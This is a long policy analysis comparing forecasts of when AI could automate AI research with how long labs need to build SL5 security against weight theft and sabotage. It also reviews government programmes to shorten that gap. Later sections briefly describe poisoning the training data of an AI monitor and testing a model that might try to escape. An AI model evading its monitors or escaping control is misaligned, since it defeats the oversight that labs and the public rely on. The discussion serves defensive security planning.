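Lifland and colleagues extended the trends in several ways. One method tracks research taste, the judgement needed to choose good experiments, and gives July or September 2027. Extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028. Their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. The rough agreement between these dates offers limited reassurance, because much of the data comes from one company over a short period. The forecast also moved by three years in three months, and it could move back.

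### Why the forecasts differ so much

Different definitions explain only part of the spread in forecasts. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is roughly as demanding a standard as Legg's full AGI, but the AI Futures Project thinks it may well arrive before 2028, several years earlier than Legg expects. Hassabis, who uses a similar definition, expects AGI in about 2028 or 2029. He made that forecast shortly before METR's report, which might explain some of the difference.

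A deeper disagreement is about how much AI will speed up its own development. If each model makes the next one arrive sooner, the milestones could come within a few years of each other. But the slowest part of a process limits how much the rest can speed it up. Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck. Staff using its most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, while overall progress had only about doubled. They may be overestimating their gains, or something else, such as limited computing power for experiments, may be holding progress back. METR still saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further gains.

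Forecasters also disagree about whether benchmarks predict how well AI does real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks overstate what AI can do, because they favour tidy tasks with answers that a machine can grade. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter research tasks than the forecasts imply. The length of the tasks that AI could do at OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted.

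This criticism applies to METR's estimate too, because the estimate measures progress on well-specified tasks. But Naam uses little data from Anthropic, the company where METR found the acceleration, so both findings could be right. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

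Recent track records favour the shorter forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. If OpenAI's goal of an AI researcher by March 2028 slipped in the same proportion, the researcher would arrive between then and September 2030. This adjustment is crude because a rule that worked over six months may not work over longer periods.

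### What the forecasters have at stake

Legg, Hassabis, OpenAI and Anthropic all have a commercial interest in people believing that AI will soon be far more capable. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion when it published its June report. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech quoted in Scientific American, accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train".

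Hype doesn't explain everything, though. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found Anthropic's August public risk report understated the acceleration of its AI development. A company trying to impress investors would more likely have exaggerated it.

METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models. Anthropic could also redact the report and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusions properly. The AI Futures Project made its name with a scenario called *AI 2027*, and it wants AI development to slow down, which early dates make more urgent.

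Some warnings come from people with mixed interests. Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, expects AI to improve much faster within a year or two as it automates AI research. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he says developers should probably slow down now, which wouldn't obviously help OpenAI's business.

For planning, 2027 to 2030 seems a reasonable range for AI that can do most AI research, assuming no deliberate slowdown. thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. Such AI could also take much longer to arrive, especially if growth in computing power slows.

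### How construction could delay AI itself

Better AI has depended on more computing power, which requires buildings, power plants and chip factories. Epoch AI argues that these take longer to build as AI companies grow, so computing power should grow more slowly. Its estimates, from around 2025, show lead times rising with the amount a lab invests.

| Lab's investment in computing power | Main constraint | Lead time |
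|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

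Each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to lead times. Because returns are so uncertain, investors are more likely to fund one increase and see what the resulting models earn before deciding on the next than to avoid some of the delay by funding several at once. Longer lead times therefore slow each round of investment. If OpenAI's stock of computing power kept growing 2.2-fold a year, it would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030. Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

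This might not delay a 2027 milestone much. A model built in 2027 will mostly use data centres that already exist or are under construction. Labs can also give training a larger share of their computing power. In its original analysis, Epoch AI thought this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one or two years. And if AI is now improving mainly through better methods, as METR's findings suggest, slower construction matters less.

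The effect would be larger after that. If the computing power available in 2027 and 2028 isn't enough to automate AI research, the next big increase may take several years to build. AI might therefore need this level of protection either quite soon or much later. AI could shorten the delay by helping with construction, but Epoch AI considers that speculative.

A shortage of electrical transformers or construction workers would delay secure data centres as well as ordinary ones. So if slow construction pushed back the date when AI needs this level of protection, security teams would gain less time than it seems.

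### Does theft matter if rivals are only months behind?

Stealing a model saves a rival little time if the rival will soon have an equally good one. 80,000 Hours puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones. Most Chinese AI companies also publish the weights of their best models, so anyone can download and run them.

That gap probably understates what a thief could gain, because outside tests usually cover only models that companies have released. METR identified three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October. A thief with access to Anthropic's servers could have taken one of those.

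Rivals also partly depend on public access to keep up. Chinese companies train their models on American models' answers, a method known as distillation. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that the best Chinese models would be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone. The Institute for Progress attributes roughly half of the catching up to distillation. If a lab kept its automated researcher for internal use, rivals couldn't query it to distil it, so the gap could grow, which would make the weights more valuable to steal.

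A few months could also matter much more once AI does most of the research. Suppose a lab's progress becomes ten times faster while a rival six months behind continues at the old pace. Over the next six months, the lab makes five years' worth of progress at the old pace and the rival makes six months' worth, so the lab's lead grows from six months to five years. At Anthropic's current speed-up of 1.9 times, the lead would grow to only about 11 months.

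The example exaggerates the advantage, because the rival would probably use AI to speed up its own work. A stolen AI researcher also needs chips, both to run and to test its ideas. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, so a Chinese thief couldn't run as many copies as the original owner. The thief would still save months of waiting when a delay would matter most.

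Harjas (2026) argues in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that a leading lab can use some of its lead to make a model safer, but loses that option if a rival steals the model. Qian asked people in Washington how much lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer (*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

Thiergart points out that China isn't the only possible attacker, since other states also have strong hacking abilities. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because those states can download open-weight models too. They could still gain from stealing a model that is good at hacking, because a few months' head start lets an attacker exploit flaws before defenders patch them. They would gain more if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models.

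The objection is weakest against sabotage, which can benefit an attacker even if it is level with its target or slightly ahead. Thiergart argues that the incentive for sabotage rises steeply as automated research takes off, because a lab that loses days or weeks then might never catch up. That claim is hard to test because nobody knows how long a delay would have to be to leave a lab permanently behind, but the attacker gains from any delay it causes.

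## Which is likely to come first, the capability or the security?

Forecasters who have compared the two dates mostly expect AI that needs SL5 to arrive before SL5 does. Some of their predictions can now be checked against what happened.

### Forecasts of both dates

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential early comparison in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He thought AGI was a real possibility within about three or four years, by mid-2027 or mid-2028. He also thought that protecting the weights from states would probably take "many years of lead times", because it needed new hardware, differently designed clusters and several rounds of testing. He concluded that the labs had to start a crash programme immediately. The essay gives no exact lead time, but if RAND's example of five years was right, even a programme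 started immediately would have finished in mid-2029, at least a year too late.

A lab that built the model before its security was ready would have to either press ahead and let China steal it, or wait for the security and risk losing its lead. Aschenbrenner worried most about the theft of an AI that could automate AI research, because a country that had been far behind could then catch up at once. Both countries would then race, and neither would have time to make the AI safe.

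Aschenbrenner thought algorithmic secrets needed this protection years before the weights did, because labs were already developing the methods that would lead to AGI. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, which meant by June 2026 at the latest. He still thought the secrets could be defended, since perhaps only dozens of people at a lab need the important details of any one breakthrough, and trading firms manage to keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

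Some people object that strict security would slow American labs down too much. Aschenbrenner replied that progress at 90 percent of full speed is better for the country than progress that a rival steals instantly. He assumes that without strict security, everything leaks. If only some of it leaks, the case for accepting the slowdown is weaker. He is more convincing when he explains that labs don't tighten security on their own because a lab that accepts a 10 percent slowdown may lose to competitors that don't.

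*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, put dates on both the capability and the security. It follows a fictional leading US company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how secure each company would be on two scales adapted from RAND's, one for weights and one for secrets. To reach a level on the weights scale, a company needs a 95 percent chance of stopping that level's attacker from stealing the weights in under two months. On the secrets scale, it has to stop the attacker from getting more than one kilobyte, about a paragraph, of the ten most valuable kilobytes from the past month.

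The table shows the forecast for OpenBrain. The second column says how many times faster its AI research goes than it would without AI.

| Date | AI research speed | Weight security | Secrets security |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1.05 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| December 2025 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| December 2026 | 2 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| April 2027 | 5 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| August 2027 | 25 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 5 | 5 |

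In the scenario, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model in February 2027. The attackers use an insider's administrator credentials to get into about 25 servers, where they extract the encryption keys by observing how the hardware behaves. Each server then sends out about 4 percent of the model, and the theft takes less than two hours. An AI that monitors the traffic detects the transfer, but OpenBrain can't get the weights back.

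The theft also leads security to improve quickly afterwards. Dean expects the US government to discover it within a month and help the company get from SL3 to SL5 in about 12 months, while published estimates for SL5 start at two years. Dean's forecast assumes a top-priority government effort and, by late 2027, a lot of help from superhuman AI.

Dean's estimates draw on two polls at AI security workshops. In January 2025, about ten participants gave a 41.5 percent chance that OpenAI's Stargate cluster, or one of similar size, would meet SL5 before 2028. Dean raised this figure because AI and government involvement both move faster in the scenario. In a November 2024 poll of 27 people, 63 percent agreed that no AI company would reach SL5 without government help and either a legal requirement or strong incentives. More than half doubted that even a government effort with a budget of over $100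 billion could reach SL5 in under six months. Both groups were small, and people who attend such workshops may be more worried than other security professionals.

*Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a 2025 post by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, also argues that AI companies are probably further from SL5 than from building models that need it. One reason is that SL5 calls for replacing much outside software with internal tools, which have fewer users to find their flaws. The post predicts that AI will help but that the disadvantage will last at least a couple of years.

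### How much security does a tenfold speed-up need?

In a comment on *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do*, a December 2024 post, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argued that a lab whose AI research has sped up tenfold should have SL5 for its weights. He thought the lab would soon afterwards need equally strong protection for its algorithmic secrets and against unauthorised use of the model on its own machines, since a foreign state, for example, might secretly use them to develop weapons. Greenblatt didn't think labs were on track and expected a "huge scramble".

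Greenblatt prioritizes protecting a lab's model weights, while Aschenbrenner prioritizes protecting its secret methods. Both may be right, because they are considering different stages. Until a lab has an AI that can do research, its methods are more valuable to steal than its weights. After that, the weights are more valuable, because a thief could use them to run a whole research workforce.

In Dean's forecast, OpenBrain passes a tenfold speed-up around June 2027 and reaches security level 5 for its model weights that December. By Greenblatt's standard, that security would come about six months late, even though the forecast is optimistic about security.

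"Ten times faster" can refer either to overall progress or to the labour that goes into it. Greenblatt still wanted SL5 if only the labour sped up that much, but was less sure it would be the top priority. The need date may already have passed at Anthropic if the measure is labour, since its staff reported a 12-fold gain to METR, but it hasn't passed if the measure is overall progress.

Greenblatt also set a high standard for the security itself, requiring an 80 to 90 percent chance that a top-priority Chinese operation would fail to steal the weights over two years. Dean's level 5 is much weaker. If attackers made a new attempt every two months, and each had an independent 5 percent chance of success, there would be only a 54 percent chance that all 12 attempts over two years failed.

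One commenter with experience in formal security replied that no measures could protect a file in use that well for two years. The commenter thought that RAND had left out several standard spying techniques, and that companies would never accept the isolation and supply-chain rules. Clients who asked for strong security had often refused the necessary measures, adopted something much weaker and treated it as equivalent. The commenter would rather prepare for the consequences of a theft, but doubted that companies would do that either, because that would mean admitting that their defences will probably fail.

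This is one anonymous person's experience, but some of the experts RAND interviewed were just as doubtful. RAND's later inference design, however, suggests that strict isolation is at least possible for some uses. The worry about weak substitutes is harder to dismiss, because a company can declare itself ready sooner by lowering its own standard. *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* points out that Anthropic loosened its ASL-3 security requirement days before announcing its ASL-3 protections.

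### What had happened by December 2026

The deadline for Aschenbrenner's predicted leak has passed, and there is no public proof that China obtained the key methods for AGI. There is good evidence that Chinese companies copied capabilities through distillation, which did not require a break-in. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes a September advisory from three US agencies, including the NSA and the FBI. The agencies accuse six Chinese companies of collecting billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

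The lack of proof of a leak is weak evidence that nothing leaked. A commenter on *How did Leo do* (2026), a review of Aschenbrenner's predictions, said China had not launched a state cyberattack to steal weights or algorithmic secrets. Another commenter replied that evidence of espionage might not have surfaced yet. Linwei Ding copied Google's files in 2022 and 2023, but US prosecutors did not announce his arrest until 2024, and a careful state operation could stay hidden for much longer.

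Aschenbrenner also expected open models to fall well behind as labs stopped publishing their methods. A two-year scorecard, also called *Situational Awareness* (2026), graded this prediction wrong because the best open Chinese models were only three to six months behind in mid-2026. But he had predicted a large American lead only if the labs kept their secrets, so the small gap could reflect leaks, distillation or good independent research. The scorecard credits the Chinese company DeepSeek with real design advances, so theft is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

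The capability forecasts in *AI 2027* at first looked too fast. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the forecasts' quantitative measures had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group moved its forecast for the takeoff, the period between full coding automation and superintelligence, from 2027 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. It later made its forecasts earlier again because of METR's assessment.

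*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), which follows 53 predictions from the AI 2027 scenario, notes that Claude Mythos Preview reached the scenario's predicted level of hacking ability about a year early. Most of the other predicted capabilities were behind schedule as of the tracker's spring summary.

Security has improved slightly more slowly than the scenario predicted. The fictional OpenBrain reaches SL3 by mid-2026, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below it in December. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below SL3. That makes them about six months behind OpenBrain, or somewhat more, although the assessments of the real companies may not use Dean's definitions.

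| Prediction | Due | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Key AGI methods leak to China (Aschenbrenner) | June 2025 to June 2026 | No public proof, but large-scale distillation |
| AI doubles the speed of AI research (Dean) | December 2026 | Close: METR measured a speed-up of about 1.9 times at Anthropic, mostly due to AI |
| Leading US lab at SL3 (*AI 2027*) | Mid-2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 |
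| Leading Chinese company above level 3 (Dean) | December 2026 | No sign of it, and most Chinese companies publish their best models' weights |
| China steals a leading US model (*AI 2027*) | February 2027 | Not yet due |
| Leading US lab at level 5 (Dean) | December 2027 | Not yet due |

The December report on OpenAI and Anthropic contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models, according to ynet. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) forecasts that an AI-led attack will steal the complete weights of a closed model.

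Dean's date for level 5 looks much too early. To meet it, the leading labs would have to gain at least two levels in a year, after gaining at most about one in the previous 18 months. The forecast allows for a sudden acceleration after a theft, but a company can't build shielded buildings or replace its chips in a few months.

### Calculating the chance of being late

Nobody knows when the security will be needed or when it will be ready, so a useful comparison has to give the chance that it will be needed before it is ready. Each date on which the security might be ready has its own chance that the need will already have arrived. The overall chance is the average of these, weighted by how likely each date is.

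Suppose SL5 is equally likely to be ready at the end of 2028, 2030 or 2032. The table uses invented probabilities that a model needing SL5 will exist by each of those dates and by one year before each.

| SL5 ready at the end of | Chance the need has come by then | Chance it had come a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 25% | 12% |
| 2030 | 50% | 40% |
| 2032 | 65% | 58% |
| Average | 47% | 37% |

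The chance that the security is late is the average of 25, 50 and 65 percent, or about 47 percent. If the lab starts and finishes a year sooner, the ready dates become the ends of 2027, 2029 and 2031. The right-hand column then applies, and the chance falls to about 37 percent.

AI arriving a year later has the same effect, because lateness depends only on the gap between the dates, and either change widens that gap by a year. If every need date is a year later, the chance that the need has come by the end of 2030 falls to 40 percent, the earlier figure for the end of 2029. The other two figures change in the same way, so the average is again 37 percent.

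The 47 percent is only as reliable as the invented numbers behind it. Someone who trusts the more aggressive capability forecasts might use 50, 80 and 90 percent instead, which would give 73 percent. The example also assumes SL5 is achievable. If there were a 20 percent chance that SL5 never becomes ready, and a 90 percent chance that AI eventually needs it, the original 47 percent would rise to 55 percent.

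Comparing only the medians, the dates by which each event is as likely as not to have happened, would hide most of this risk. In the version where AI arrives a year later, security still has a 37 percent chance of being late, even though the median ready date is the end of 2030, a year before the median need date at the end of 2031.

*AI 2027* can be misread in a similar way. It treats 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI, but the median forecasts behind it were somewhat later. Dean's security dates also assume the scenario's fast progress, so they can't be combined with a slower capability forecast to conclude that SL5 will arrive years before AGI. Slower AI progress would give governments less reason to hurry and security teams less help from AI.

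Another common mistake is to count the lead time from today. Estimates of build time normally count from when somebody commits to the work, and no lab has publicly committed to a full SL5 training site. In the example, starting a year later would move the ready dates to the end of 2029, 2031 and 2033. The chances that the capability arrives by the first two dates are 40 and 58 percent. If the chance for 2033 is 70 percent, the average rises to 56 percent. Each time a lab postpones the start by another year, this risk grows, even if its estimate of the construction time stays the same.

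### When the dates depend on each other

The calculation treats the two dates as unrelated, but in *AI 2027* better AI leads to the theft, which leads to better security. If the need is equally likely to come at the end of 2027, 2029 or 2031, and SL5 is still equally likely to be ready at the end of 2028, 2030 or 2032, the result depends on which dates tend to occur together. The average delay in this table counts a case as zero when security is on time.

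| Relationship | Chance of being late | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| The dates are unrelated | 67% | 1.6 years |
| Early AI always brings early security | 100% | 1 year |
| Early AI always brings late security | 67% | 2 years |

Early AI might bring early security if AI speeds up the engineering or frightens governments into acting. SL5 is then always late, but never by more than a year. Early AI could also bring late security, for example if an AI boom took the electricians and transformers that secure sites need. The chance of being late is then the same as for unrelated dates, but the worst delay is five years. The chance of being late therefore doesn't fully measure the danger, since attackers have far more time to target a model left unprotected for five years than one left unprotected for a few months.

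If the start of security work depends on when dangerous AI appears, starting earlier can also help more than AI arriving later. Suppose a government begins the work only when it sees a dangerous model, and then needs three years. If the model arrives a year later, so does the security, and the gap between the two is still three years. Starting a year before the model appears would cut the gap to two years.

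Security work can slow AI progress. If it made research 10 percent slower, as in Aschenbrenner's example, three years of progress would take three years and four months. Starting that work early would then bring the ready date forward and push the need date back. Anthropic has delayed its next training run by at least six weeks while it strengthens its security. If that pause delayed the need date by six weeks, it would lower the chance of being late in the original example by only about one percentage point. The pause might not delay the need date at all, because another lab could be first to build a model that needs this security.

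### The value of partial security

All these calculations treat a lab as either ready or not ready, but a lab at SL4 is much harder to rob than one at SL3. Suppose a model that needs SL5 exists for two years before SL5 is ready. If attackers have a 50 percent chance of stealing it each year at SL3 and a 20 percent chance at SL4, the chance of a theft over the two years is 75 percent at SL3 and 36 percent at SL4. SL5 is equally late in both cases, but SL4 cuts the chance of a theft by more than half. (These are invented numbers too.)

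Partial security also works better while attackers are holding back. Aschenbrenner argued that American labs only have to stay ahead of the effort China is making, which in 2024 was probably well short of its maximum. SL4 could therefore protect a model for a while even if an all-out operation would succeed. But a lab can't easily tell when the effort has increased, and the arrival of an automated AI researcher would make a state try harder.

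Security is still useful if it stops everyone except the strongest states. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* points out that a leading state that stole a model would have reason to guard its copy, because it wouldn't want terrorists to have the model either. The theft would still be very serious, but the model might not spread much further. If criminal gangs can steal it too, probably nobody could contain it.

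Partial security may do less against sabotage. The same post argues that once a lab has reasonable security, corrupting a model could be much easier than stealing it. For example, an attacker might slip poisoned examples into the training data of a smaller AI that monitors the main one for dangerous behaviour. A lab therefore needs a separate date for when its defences against sabotage will be ready.

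## What can be started now without slowing AI development?

A lab can pay now for the parts of SL5 that take years, such as shielded buildings and better chips, and decide later whether to run its models at SL5 and accept the restrictions that puts on daily work. Nevo argued in a 2025 proposal for the Institute for Progress that creating this option doesn't in itself slow AI progress.

Designing a secure site, running a small pilot or setting up a vetting scheme needn't delay a training run. Shielding a commercial data centre might delay its opening, though, and secure sites compete with ordinary ones for electricians and transformers.

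### Is the option worth buying?

Paying early for security makes sense if people know which parts take longest to build, those parts will still be useful when needed, and somebody then activates the security measures. Suppose, using invented figures, that secure construction adds $3 billion to the cost of a very large campus, and rebuilding its halls later would cost $15 billion. A 20 percent chance of having to rebuild has an expected cost of $3 billion, so if nothing else goes wrong, the early work pays for itself once the chance of needing SL5 exceeds 20 percent. Doubts about the other assumptions, such as whether the early work will still be useful, raise that threshold quickly.

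| Assumption | Chance of needing SL5 at which early work breaks even |
|---|---|
| The early work is usable, and the lab switches to SL5 when it needs to | 20% |
| The early work has only a 50 percent chance of being usable | 40% |
| The same, and the lab has only a 50 percent chance of switching to SL5 | 80% |

Early work saves no money for a lab that never switches to SL5, because that lab has nothing to rebuild. The calculation leaves out the main reasons to prepare, which are the years saved and the damage from a theft, so the true thresholds should be lower.

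We only partly know which parts of a secure site will be slow to build. The SL5 draft lists them but leaves open, for example, whether a weight enclave needs its own building. The list can also get shorter. In May 2025 Thiergart said it was an open question whether a lab could keep running models at SL5 at all, and by 2026 RAND had a design for doing so. Thiergart also asked what a radically simpler training system would look like, which RAND's design doesn't show. It therefore seems sensible to start with what almost any secure training site would need, such as enough power in one place and a building that crews can shield without tearing it apart.

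Some early work keeps its value much longer than other work. Chips become outdated fastest, but they are also the easiest part to buy late. WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026) describes a $100 billion, 1.8-gigawatt AI campus planned for federal land in Paducah, Kentucky. The developer expects to spend about 30 percent of that on construction and power, and the rest on servers, chips and other equipment. The Department of Energy expects construction to finish in 2031. At NVIDIA's pace of one generation a year, accelerators bought today would be about five generations old by then.

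So the option should include designing the accelerators' security features, which a vendor can carry over to later chips, but not stockpiling the accelerators themselves. The building needs spare floor strength, power and cooling to suit chips that don't exist yet. Vetting has to be repeated, but the investigators, forms and legal permissions behind it stay useful for much longer. The drawback of buying chips late is that the lab may have to join a queue.

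The weakest assumption is that someone will turn the security on. The SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able to do so within three to six months of deciding to, but a lab with rivals close behind will find that decision hard. Nevo leaves open whether adoption would be voluntary, rewarded or compulsory. A lab could commit in advance to turning the security on when a specific trigger is met, such as a measured speed-up in its AI research, so that its executives don't have to make the decision under competitive pressure.

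A government might also make the decision. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that under the US framework for reviewing new models, companies would keep a submitted model in a high-security environment for up to 30 days, log access in detail, and limit their own employees' access. The framework is voluntary and the details are second-hand, but officials have evidently thought about restricting a lab's use of its own model.

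### Nevo's programme

Nevo gives two reasons why companies won't prepare enough by themselves. Much of the harm from a stolen or sabotaged model falls on other people, so a company that counts only its own losses will spend too little. A company that invests heavily in security also puts itself at a disadvantage if its competitors don't do the same.

Competition is a bigger obstacle to using SL5 than to preparing for it, because preparation mostly requires money and does less to slow development. But a lab could spend that money on computing power instead. As evidence of weak incentives, Nevo pointed out in 2025 that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, while OpenAI had promised no concrete security measures for comparable models. OpenAI has since come close to SL3, so labs may do more than they promise, but their promises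 still give little reason to expect SL5.

The programme would begin with a feasibility study by the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models. They would check whether any existing sites are worth converting, write detailed construction requirements and work out who has the legal authority to run a secure AI facility.

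The next step is small pilot sites that would run models but not pretrain them (pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training). Engineers would test individual SL5 components there, staff would learn to work under the restrictions, and agencies would use the sites for sensitive jobs. A pilot site could also host a model that was found to need protection only after training, provided nobody had already stolen it.

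If the pilots succeed, the government would build full-scale SL5 sites for tens of billions of dollars. It would own them and run them in partnership with companies, much as the Department of Energy does with its national laboratories.

Suppose the study took 6 months, the pilot 18 and the main construction 30 (these durations are invented). If the steps were done strictly in order, the first full-scale site would be finished after four and a half years, well beyond the two to three years Nevo allows for the sprint. The government could save some of that time by securing land and power for the large site during the pilot, since neither depends much on the pilot's results.

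Work on chips can also go on in parallel. Nevo wants the government to release some of its methods for resisting tampering and suppressing stray signals, which it has sometimes kept from industry, and to fund research until prototypes work in realistic conditions. This would shorten the wait for better chips, but a vendor would still have to commit to putting the result into a product.

Two federal agencies would design a process for vetting AI staff without slowing hiring too much. The process may require exceptions to employment law, and Nevo cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent.

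Under the proposed adversary testing, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every three months, using zero-days, break-ins and deception, and sometimes starting with an employee's login. Companies would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. The tests could begin at existing sites, so labs would learn which defences fail before building new sites that rely on them. The agencies might be reluctant to use their best zero-days, though, because a lab that notices one will want it patched.

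Nevo also suggests stockpiling critical components, as the United States does with oil. Stockpiling would suit electrical transformers, which last for decades, much better than accelerators. Each part of the programme would be useful on its own, so work can start on any part without waiting for the White House to approve all of it.

### What governments have done

The US government's July 2025 plan for AI, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls for technical standards for high-security AI data centres that can resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is close to the definition of SL5. But this part of the plan is about running models, not training them, at military and intelligence sites. For commercial labs, the plan recommends only that agencies help developers protect their work from hackers, insiders and other threats. It also proposes agreements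 giving the Pentagon priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency, which might let a secure site skip the queue for chips.

White House officials expected to carry out the AI Action Plan's policies within six to twelve months, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan And Accompanying Executive Orders*. NIST published its first draft on AI data centre security, SP 800-239, on 27 July 2026, just over twelve months after the plan's release. In it, Guo and Tomlinson recommend that operators log the queries a model receives and the answers it gives, check every user and device continuously instead of trusting those already inside the network, and require a person to approve critical actions such as putting a model into production.

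The NIST draft also advises operators to design security in from the start because adding it later costs more. But it leaves most of the slow parts, such as buildings and supply chains, to a related initiative, so architects still have no NIST specifications to work from. The draft is voluntary, although according to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the final version could end up in federal contracts, as earlier NIST publications have. If that happens, chip vendors and builders would have a customer asking for the same security measures.

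The White House's June 2026 memorandum on AI and national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave officials 90 days to draw up a roadmap for computing resources, which should include commissioning AI facilities with high security requirements. It also gave agencies 120 days to arrange help for companies, which may cover data centre security, joint research and vetting. The facilities depend on funding from Congress.

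Agencies may get some secure computing sooner by using existing buildings. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan to run a commercial AI cloud inside data centres already accredited for classified work. These sites have already been physically secured and inspected, though accreditation doesn't make them SL5.

In August 2026 IFP recommended that the government agree on guidelines for SL4 and SL5 and build a prototype cluster at one of those levels. AI companies and chipmakers would contribute hardware. The cluster would protect weights and be a safer place to test a model that might try to escape. Another proposed data centre would let outsiders verify what its machines are doing. IFP wants the two kept separate because some verification equipment gives attackers extra ways in. IFP also recommended faster grid connections,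 easier approval of power lines and quicker permits for data centres.

The White House accord of September 2026 has the nearest deadlines. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments signed by six companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the deadlines set on 3 December. By the end of December, each company should have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor model safety, and should have announced a process for introducing internal controls. By 31 January 2027, minimum standards for those controls are due, and a committee of each board should have met to review compliance. The controls mostly concern how models behave, such as whether they break into other systems, so a company could meet every deadline without making its weights harder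 to steal.

| Measure | Lead time it could shorten |
|---|---|
| AI Action Plan's security standards | Design, once agencies publish standards that cover buildings |
| NIST SP 800-239 | Almost none directly, because it mainly describes good practice |
| June 2026 memorandum | Construction, vetting and security research, if Congress pays and companies take part |
| IFP's guidelines and prototype cluster | Design, testing and staff training, but this is only a proposal |
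| IFP's power and permit reforms | Construction of secure and ordinary sites alike, also a proposal |
| White House accord | None, because it describes good practice in auditing and control |

None of these measures commits anybody to building an SL5 site for training.

### Rewards for secure sites

Thiergart suggested giving labs cheaper power, or exemptions from some building regulations, if they reach a certain security level. According to Mondaq, a July 2025 US executive order already eases permits for data centres, opens federal land to them and directs the Commerce Department to support projects with loans, grants and tax incentives. Officials could reserve the best terms for sites that include the security features that take a long time to build.

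A faster permit might be worth more than a subsidy. If opening a 1-gigawatt site a year sooner is worth $5 billion, as the Carnegie Endowment's figures suggest, opening a site the size of Paducah a year sooner would be worth about $9 billion, three times the hypothetical $3 billion for secure construction. The government could therefore offset the cost of security with a faster permit instead of cash, provided that the extra building work didn't take up the year saved.

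A permit office could reward security features that an inspector can check on the plans and during construction, such as continuous shielding or trenches for hardened conduit, and take back the benefit if the builder leaves them out. It can't reward a security level that the site won't reach for years. Exemptions from building rules look like a worse incentive than cheap power, because they could add to the local opposition that already delays data centres.

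Federal land is a good place to try this because the government, as landlord, can put security requirements in the lease. MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project* (2026) reports that the government has begun lease negotiations for a 1-gigawatt data centre at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, a former nuclear weapons plant. The final award depends on safety and security reviews, among other approvals. If the government wants SL5 features there, it should ask for them before signing the lease.

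General permit reform could undermine these rewards, because if every data centre gets a fast permit, a lab that shields its halls gets no faster a permit than one that doesn't. IFP proposes special industrial zones with faster permits in communities that volunteer, and federal agencies would assess each zone's security before choosing it. Assessing the security of the buildings as well would preserve the reward for shielding them.

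### Unused sites and concentrated power

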